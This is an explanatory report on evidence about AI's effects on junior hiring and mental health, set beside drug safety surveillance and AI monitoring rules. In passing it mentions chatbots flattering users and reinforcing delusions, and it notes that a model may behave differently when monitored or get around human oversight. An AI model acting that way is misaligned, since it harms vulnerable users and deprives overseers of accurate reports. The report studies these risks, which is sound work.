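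| Change in junior share of hires per standard deviation of exposure | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires more than firms with similar exposure to AI and remote work that had not advertised any. This is better evidence than an exposure score because it reflects what firms did about remote work, although firms were not randomly assigned to go remote.

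When two explanations overlap, a regression tends to attribute the effect to the one measured more accurately. The remote-work measure records what employers offered, whereas the AI score is a language model's judgement about tasks. Lambert and Schindler tested for this problem with simulations in which only AI affected hiring. The regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in at least 5% of runs only once they had added as much noise to the AI score as there was real information in it.

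That result depends on the simulations' assumption that the errors were random. Lambert and Schindler also used three different AI scores to correct one another and estimated how reliable each score was. Reliability should lie between 0 and 1, but their estimates ranged from −11 to +5. The errors in these scores therefore do not seem to be simple random noise, and the simulations may understate the risk of blaming the wrong cause.

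Lambert and Schindler do not claim to have ruled out large effects of AI. Their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they had no records of which firms had adopted AI. Their estimates also assume parallel trends, and the decline began around 2020 in some of their job-advertisement data.

### Opposite answers from two sets of records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis with the ADP data and got the reverse. When they tested the two factors separately, AI exposure predicted a fall of 1.06 points in the junior share of hires between 2019 and 2025, and remote-work exposure predicted a fall of 0.32 points. When they tested them together, AI exposure predicted a larger fall of 1.52 points, while remote-work exposure predicted a rise of 0.59 points.

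The two teams used almost the same equation and the same exposure scores, so their disagreement must come mainly from their data. Lambert and Schindler take their hiring records mostly from online résumés and identify junior hires by job title and work history. The payroll study uses age instead. A 40-year-old who changes careers and takes an entry-level job would count as junior in Lambert and Schindler's data but not in the payroll study.

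The payroll result also has a timing problem. In the joint analysis, AI exposure was already associated with a fall of 0.64 points in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT was released. That was more than 40% of the fall by 2025. The estimate for 2018 was 0.59 points below the one for 2019, so changes of this size can happen without generative AI.

A third source, the American Community Survey, suggests that the payroll gap may not represent the whole country. In this large government survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with an interval from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point gain. The ADP data show a gap of 13.2 points for the same period. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education,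 health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

Some young people may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside the sample. ADP's clients tend to be larger than average, and the main analysis includes only firms with records for the whole period, so it misses new companies. If start-ups hired some of the graduates whom large firms turned away, the payroll data would overstate the overall fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they allowed firms to enter and leave the sample, but it still included few small firms.

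### Firms that adopted AI, and firms that did not

All these studies compare occupations that AI could affect. Finding out who uses it is more direct. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's statistics agency to survey workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching. In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces said whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. The economists linked the answers to monthly government records of earnings and hours.

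Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had effects close to zero on earnings and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers did not, but the older records show that they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Difference-in-differences removed this earlier advantage, which a comparison from a single month would have counted as an effect of chatbots.

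Early-career employment had declined in several exposed Danish occupations, much as in the US. If AI adoption were responsible, the decline should have been larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but there was no difference. The data could still be consistent with a fall of up to about a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of employment at those workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain at most

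0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

of a total decline of about 0.6 points, or roughly a quarter.

That is strong evidence against one explanation, that firms adopting chatbots then hire fewer beginners than firms that don't. It is weaker evidence about AI's total effect, partly because the comparison group also used AI, so the study compares more adoption with less. Even where employers offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% did so every day.

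Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect shared by both groups, a problem economists call the missing intercept. Suppose adopters hire 10% fewer beginners because of AI, and non-adopters do the same because they expect to need fewer staff soon. The comparison shows no effect, although 10% fewer beginners are hired. It can also show an effect when there is none overall, if adopters grow by taking staff from their rivals.

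Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such market-wide effects and concluded that they were small. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Neither finding rules out a larger effect on beginners. Early-career workers make up only about 8% of employment in the study, so a fall in their numbers would barely change the total. The survey also covered only people with jobs, so it left out anyone who had failed to find one.

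The Danish results also stop in December 2024, so they can show how employers responded to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 but not to later systems. In the ADP data, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew from about 13 points in 2024 to about 20 by the middle of 2026.

American studies of adopters have produced results that differ from the Danish study's and from each other's. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, and found that these firms reduced junior employment by hiring fewer people. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) used business spending records from Ramp, an expense management company. According to SIEPR, they found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, with the growth concentrated among the heaviest spenders.

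The Ramp result is evidence against the idea that adopting AI quickly leads firms to shrink, but growing firms may be more likely to buy AI. Ramp's customers also include a larger share of technology companies than American firms in general. And total employment could rise 10% while entry-level jobs decline, which is roughly the pattern in the payroll study.

### Could an experiment settle it?

The programming trials randomized tasks, which can show whether AI makes people faster but not whether their employers then hire fewer graduates. To study hiring, researchers would have to randomize firms. For example, an AI company could offer free access and training to a random half of the firms that applied, then count how many people under 26 each firm hired over the next two or three years.

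The main difficulty is that firms without the offer could still use AI. In Denmark, 28% of workers used chatbots daily at workplaces with encouragement, training and a company chatbot, compared with 7% at workplaces with none of these. If the free offer made the same difference, it would raise daily use by 21 points. Suppose that junior hiring would fall by 10% if everyone used AI daily, and that the effect is proportional to use. The trial would then have to detect a fall of about 2%. If the change in a firm's junior hiring typically differs from the average by 50 percentage points, the trial would need about 10,000 firms in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting that fall.

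Even this trial would show only how AI changes hiring at the firms that use it. Investigators can't randomize a whole economy, so they would miss market-wide effects.

Records linking firms' hiring to their AI adoption would help more than another exposure score. The ADP study could not make this link because the firms in its data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that used Anthropic's Claude most heavily for their size, and it fell least in the states that used it least. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but states with heavy AI use may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

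With firms' consent, a payroll company could match its records to AI companies' billing data and give researchers the matched data without names. Economists could then test the two explanations in cases where their predictions differ, for instance by comparing fully office-based firms that adopted AI with those that did not. They would still need to account for why some firms adopted AI and others didn't.

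An AI company could reduce that worry by randomizing the order in which firms get a new product, as a health service could do with clinics. But a wait of a few months may be too short to affect hiring, and firms that know they will soon get the product may change their plans early. The method would work best for products that take a year or more to reach everyone.

The first edition of the payroll study appeared in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Stanford team now updates its main results every month, so a similar gap could become visible sooner. Finding its cause will probably take longer than detecting it, and the cause affects what governments should do. Lambert and Schindler argue that if remote work is responsible, firms could largely fix the problem by managing and training beginners better, but if AI is responsible, governments may need stronger measures such as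 wage subsidies. Governments need not wait for economists to agree before helping young people who can't find a first job, because that help would be useful in either case.

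## Chatbots and mental health

No records track how chatbots affect their users' state of mind in the way that payroll records track how many young people employers hire. People who confide in a chatbot may also already be lonelier or more distressed than people who don't. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of these effects. One analysed how people were using ChatGPT, and the other was a randomized trial.

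### Voice conversations on the platform and in a trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. In a separate preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most of these signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. These data alone don't show whether voice mode draws people into an emotional relationship with the chatbot.

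The trial had different results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

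In the trial, typed conversations contained more emotional signs than spoken ones. Phang and colleagues therefore suspect that people who want emotional contact choose voice mode, which would explain the pattern among ordinary users. About 70% of the participants had never used voice mode, so some may have been reserved with it at first. Still, the trial gave good reason to doubt that voice mode itself makes conversations more emotional, as almost 400,000 conversations had seemed to suggest.

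The main outcomes came from questionnaires. "Emotional dependence" covers distress at being separated from the chatbot, and "problematic use" covers compulsive use that interferes with daily life. These are the results from March 2025, in points on each scale:

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice, compared with text | Expressive voice, compared with text | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
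| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people (0–5) | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

All these differences are small. Participants' loneliness at the start typically differed from the average by 0.77 points, about twenty times the largest loneliness difference in the table. People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

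Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could be responsible. Taking part in a study may also reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which loneliness fell even in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring.

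### Participants chose how long to chat

The last column of the table attracted a lot of concern, because people who used ChatGPT more ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But participants could go beyond the required five minutes as often as they liked, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Because the trial did not randomly assign usage time, the link between heavy use and loneliness is observational, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

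Loneliness may have caused the heavy use. People who had less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened afterwards. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot for company.

The choice of minutes also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Voice users spent longer with the chatbot, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, against 4.4 for text. Fang and colleagues compared the groups after adjusting for time spent, which can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that voice makes everyone chat for five minutes longer but has no effect on loneliness:

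| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| People who want company | 10 minutes, loneliness 3 | 15 minutes, loneliness 3 |
| Everyone else | 5 minutes, loneliness 2 | 10 minutes, loneliness 2 |

If half the people in each group want company, average loneliness is 2.5 in both. But among people who chat for 10 minutes, loneliness is 3 for text users and 2 for voice users. An analyst who adjusts for minutes will wrongly conclude that voice reduces loneliness by one point and that extra minutes increase it. Some of the apparent benefit of voice in the real trial could have arisen this way. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, without adjusting for minutes, would avoid the problem.

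### Chatbots that try to be friends

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The researchers made five versions of an AI model by adjusting its internal calculations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, simulated emotions and signs of personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

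| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm versions made people more attached without measurably changing their health. They also became less appealing with time. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that chose between models after a single conversation would overestimate how much people would keep liking the warmer one. Any short A/B test has this risk, including the one OpenAI ran before its flattering GPT-4o update.

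About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern is based on changes in people's ratings, not a diagnosis, so it is unclear how many of these people would go on to have real difficulties.

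After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had only one conversation and returned a month later. The people who discussed emotional topics for a month had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who discussed politics had better emotional health. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit more than that they did harm, but people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them.

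Smaller trials have compared a chatbot with another activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people spent 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a 21-day trial of this design with 183 people found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. The trial had the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, but a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

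A product designed to improve well-being may have different effects from a companion chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of the Flourish app among university students. Compared with the control group, students given the app became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging, but these effects were only 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations.

These trials show that a large average harm within a month is unlikely for the people and products tested, but they provide little evidence about later years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, another companion app, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. Perhaps the harm takes more than a month to develop. But the users chose how much to use the app, and only 439 of the 1,182 answered the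 second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but the correction depends on assumptions about why they did not reply.

### What OpenAI can count

Companies can search conversations for signs of distress among far more people than any trial could enrol. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who show such signs in a given week. Platformer converted these into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

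| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these estimates considerably, because the signs are so rare. Suppose 1,000 in every million users express suicidal intent, and a classifier finds 800 of them but wrongly flags about 700 (0.07%) of the other 999,000. The company would report a share of 0.15% instead of the true 0.10%, and almost half the flagged users would not have expressed suicidal intent.

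OpenAI appears not to have published newer estimates of these shares. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) multiplied the same 0.15% by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. The number went up because ChatGPT had more users, not because anyone had measured the share again. OpenAI has said that later figures may not be comparable with the first ones, so an apparent trend could reflect a change in method.

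Even a perfectly measured share would not show whether ChatGPT had raised or lowered anyone's risk. Many people have suicidal thoughts that have nothing to do with a chatbot, and some of them will type those thoughts into one. The share could even rise while harm fell, if ChatGPT became better at helping people in distress and more of them came to it, or fall while harm rose, if it became so cautious that they stopped confiding in it.

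The estimates are still useful for deciding where safeguards matter. A weekly share of 0.15% means that the chatbot's responses to suicidal users could affect a very large number of people. OpenAI also measures those responses directly, and in October 2025 it reported that a new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports a more recent company figure of about 99% in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These results show that the newer models respond more as OpenAI's clinical advisers think they should, but they don't show how many people are safer as a result.

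OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, has a similar gap. When ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, they took one or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This figure doesn't show how much the reminders helped, because many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by leaving out the reminder in a random sample of chats.

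### What doctors have seen

Researchers can use psychiatric records to identify illnesses that they cannot confirm from chatbot conversations. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for mentions of chatbots. They found cases in which chatbot use seemed to have made patients worse, mostly by strengthening delusions. Futurism reports that the researchers found 181 notes mentioning chatbots and saw signs of harm in dozens of patients.

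These numbers can't give a rate of harm. A chatbot appears in a patient's notes only if someone mentions it and a doctor thinks it worth recording, so the researchers did not know how many patients used one. Doctors may be more likely to record a chatbot that agreed with a patient's delusion than one that persuaded a patient to seek help. Illness can also increase chatbot use, for instance when someone with mania is awake most of the night.

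Case reports give more detail about the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His symptoms improved only a little during six weeks of treatment, and he began to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have interfered with his recovery, but his heavy use seems to have begun too late to explain why he first became ill. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

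Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, offer a plausible explanation for how a chatbot could make delusions worse. They propose that a vulnerable person's intensive use combines with the chatbot's tendency to agree and to invent facts. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use these systems, accepts that case evidence can suggest such explanations but says this evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

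The most serious cases have become public through families, journalists and courts. Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. A transcript may be strong evidence that a chatbot responded badly to someone in danger, but a count of known cases cannot show whether suicide has become more common among users. If a product has 100 million users and their normal suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, about 10,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the product has no effect, many of them shortly after using it.

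Other cases may never be discovered. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations in which she had told ChatGPT about her distress. Her therapist had not known that she was suicidal, so a study of the therapist's notes would probably have missed both her risk of suicide and the role ChatGPT played in her life.

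### Three hundred deaths in fifty thousand

National statistics include every recorded death, whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot. But a serious harm can be too small to see in them. Suppose that a country would have 50,000 suicides a year without chatbots, 30% of them among people who now use one. If chatbot use raises those people's risk by 2%, the additional deaths are

50,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 300

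An extra 300 suicides a year would be a terrible loss, but would add only 0.6% to a total of 50,000. Even if the underlying risk stayed the same, chance would typically move a yearly count of that size by about 220. Real counts vary much more. In the United States, which has roughly 50,000 suicides a year, CDC figures show a fall of about 1,500 from 2019 to 2020 and a rise of about 2,200 the following year. An increase of 300 would not stand out, and would be even harder to notice if it built up over several years as more people began to use chatbots.

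Knowing which of the dead had used a chatbot would help, but not enough. Investigators would find 15,300 deaths among users instead of the expected 15,000. A 2% error in the expected number would be as large as the effect, which is also why vaccine surveillance struggles to detect small rises in common events. Users and non-users almost certainly differ by more than that in age, income and previous illness.

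Harm is easier to detect if it is concentrated. Suppose the same 300 deaths all occur among the heaviest 1% of users, a group that would otherwise have had 150 suicides. The group's total rises to 450, three times the expected number. Investigators who could identify these users would easily see the excess, even though the national total would be the same as in the previous case. They would still have to work out how much of the excess arose because people in crisis used the chatbot more, since that could also produce a large excess.

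### The argument over smartphones

Researchers have disagreed for years about a similar question, whether smartphones and social media harm teenagers' mental health. Depression and self-harm among teenagers rose in the United States and several other countries from about 2012, as these technologies became common. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that they caused much of the rise. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replies that most studies have found small or mixed associations, and that young people who are already struggling may use social media more.

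The dispute has been hard to settle partly because almost all teenagers got smartphones within a few years, which left few comparable teenagers without them. Other things changed too, including how often doctors looked for depression. Chatbots have also spread quickly, among people who already use social media, so a rise in distress after 2022 could be due to chatbots, social media, both or neither.

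Institutions sometimes act before researchers agree. The Korea Times reported that in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children. The settlement does not establish what caused the rise in depression, and it came more than a decade after the rise began. A similar delay would be far too long for chatbots, because developers replace their models several times a year.

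### Questions for trials and questions for linked records

Trials can ethically test features a developer would be willing to give everyone, such as break reminders, a less flattering tone or prompts to contact a friend. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This would rule out the unannounced A/B tests that companies often use for other features. People who agree to take part may also be less vulnerable than those who don't.

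Investigators could study heavy chatbot use without asking anyone to use a chatbot more. They could recruit adults who already spend hours a day with one and want to cut down, then help a random half of them do so. If that half became less lonely than the others, heavy use would probably have caused some of the loneliness, provided the help did not include other support.

Experiments can also test how a chatbot responds to a crisis without involving anyone at risk. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group, tested the teen version of ChatGPT with more than a dozen accounts and found that it often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough and that none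 produced a timely alert. Repeating the test with a longer wait would quickly settle the dispute.

A trial could not measure a small effect on suicide. Investigators can't ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they suspect of making things worse, and a 2% increase in risk is too small for a trial of any feasible size to detect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting it, a trial with two equal groups would have to continue until about 80,000 participants had died by suicide.

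Suicide, psychosis and effects that take years therefore need health records linked to the dates and amounts of chatbot use, as in the earlier example of an insurer looking for mania. Investigators would also need:

- permission from users, or a law that allows the research without it
- an independent body that matches accounts to people and removes their names, since many people use several accounts or a rival product
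- diagnoses and prescriptions from before the person began using chatbots, to separate new illness from old
- hospital admissions and deaths among non-users as well as users

With such records, investigators could compare each person's health during periods of heavy and light use. Lasting differences between people could not then explain the result, but a crisis could still cause both the heavy use and the hospital admission. A change that users did not choose would give a fairer comparison. ChatGPT's version for teenagers, which OpenAI began to introduce in August 2026, turns on automatically for anyone the company knows or estimates to be under 18. Investigators could compare emergency visits for self-harm among users just below and just above that age, who are otherwise much alike. Young people also leave school and move to adult health services at about 18, so investigators would have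 to check whether any difference they found already existed before August 2026.

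## What laws and laboratories ask of monitoring

No one is currently required to link health records to chatbot use. For medicines, the law already largely specifies who must collect which evidence, and whether before or after the product goes on sale. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for AI.

### Trials first, then surveillance

The FDA has traditionally required at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a new drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Surveillance after approval is meant to find harms the trials missed. Most trials that support approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

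*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a "safety event", defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new or stronger boxed warning, or a public safety notice from the agency. Only three drugs were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, several times as long as most of the original trials.

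These figures are based on the regulator's actions, so a drug whose harm nobody has noticed counts as safe. Some of the 4.2 years may also have passed after doctors first suspected a problem.

### Approval with a trial still owed

Patients with a fatal illness may not want to wait for long trials. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness because it improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

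Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs (1.15–4.21), after adjusting for other characteristics. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), a median of 2.2 years after approval.

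The difference between 69% and 32% is not evidence that drugs have become more dangerous, because Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary additions to a drug's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not. Only 6 of the 52 drugs got a new boxed warning, 4 were the subject of a safety notice and 2 left the market for safety reasons. That makes at most 12 drugs, or 23%, since some may appear in more than one count.

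The cancer study also suggests that regulators find more safety problems when they require a safety analysis. Of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory study had to include one, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. But the FDA may have required the analyses for drugs it was already worried about, which would explain part of the difference.

The lymphoma drug Tazverik shows what a confirmatory trial can add. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2020, when about 1.7% of patients in the available data had developed a second cancer. In the confirmatory trial, 18 of 318 patients on Tazverik (5.7%) developed a new blood cancer or related disorder, compared with none in the control group, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Alerts on Increased Blood Cancer Risk with Tazverik*. The manufacturer, Ipsen, withdrew the drug in March 2026 (Ipsen, 2026).

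Spontaneous reports would have been hard to interpret here. Many lymphoma patients have already had chemotherapy, which can cause blood cancers, so a doctor who saw one case could not tell what had caused it. In the trial, both groups took the same two drugs, and only one group also took Tazverik.

A promised trial is useful only if the company finishes it. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes concerns that companies miss their deadlines and that the FDA's oversight is lax. Recruiting becomes harder once a drug is on sale, because patients can get it without risking assignment to the control group. Congress has since allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval. The FDA's 2025 draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining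 Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, explains how the agency would interpret "underway".

Laws can also require monitoring that can't show what a product caused. South Korea made companies study many new drugs after approval, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 of these studies. None had a comparison group. In one, 40% of patients had an adverse event, but the study can't show how many would have had one without the drug.

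### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its main monitoring duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its AI system in proportion to the risks. The provider must follow a written plan to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This is close to what Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to do, and it has the same gap, because a provider could comply without measuring whether the system left people better or worse off.

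Article 73 covers serious incidents. An incident qualifies if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident to national authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or a reasonable likelihood that it did. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. For comparison, OpenAI took 29 days to warn Australia after finding the Medicare breach.

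Those deadlines suit sudden events but do little for a slow-acting failure, because the provider may never become aware of an incident. Suppose a hiring system slightly lowers the scores of applicants over 50. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which could have many causes, and only someone who compares thousands of applications will find the pattern. If the monitoring plan under Article 72 includes that comparison, it could lead to a report under Article 73.

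Companies also have more time to prepare. An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall under other rules. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. California has a separate law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI intends to comply with both. It covers released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses only internally, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

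### Six kinds of monitoring

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. Rao and colleagues used three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, and grouped the answers by six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
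| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Reliable correct answers to check it against are often missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | There is little research on how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it is being monitored |
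| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organizations do not check for breaches of their own terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Nobody has agreed how to measure benefits to people |

Emotional dependence and loss of skill would mostly come under human factors. This category made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. The evidence is fairly weak, since the comparison depends on who attended the workshop and which papers the team selected.

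Some difficulties affect every kind of monitoring. There are few trusted standards, companies have little incentive to share incidents, and qualified staff are hard to hire. Participants also said that tracking performance over long periods takes extra work, and one complained of waiting months for permission to run field studies. Another asked who could act on a problem once it was found. For slow-acting failures, answering that question may matter as much as better statistics.

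### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual transition gives people, governments and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and write rules for it. If a developer kept its systems private for years and then released a very powerful one, society would have to adapt all at once, and the developer would have no practice handling real misuse.

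The strongest evidence for this view is that nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose system. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that AI models can perform unexpectedly in real use even after rigorous testing. Errors in a weaker system also usually do less harm, and the developer can use them to design tests for the next system.

How much a developer learns from a gradual release depends on how quickly harm appears. Suppose a company gives a new system to 1% of users in January, 10% in April and everyone in July. If a harm appears within six weeks, the company can stop after exposing 1% of users. If it takes 18 months to appear, the January group won't show it until July of the following year, when everyone else will have been using the system for at least a year. Gradual release limits slow-acting harms only if each step lasts as long as the harm takes to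 appear, and no company releases products that slowly.

The order in which people get access also matters. If enthusiasts get the system first, they will differ from the people still waiting, whereas a random order would make the first stage a trial. OpenAI also said in its essay that the balance of benefits and dangers might shift as systems became more capable, in which case it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

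### The case for evidence before release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed regulating foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, under a system adapted from the FDA's. Developers would need a regulator's approval before putting the most capable models on the market, and they would have to prove that a model was safe enough. Regulators would have access to the models and examine the evidence directly instead of relying on the company's summary.

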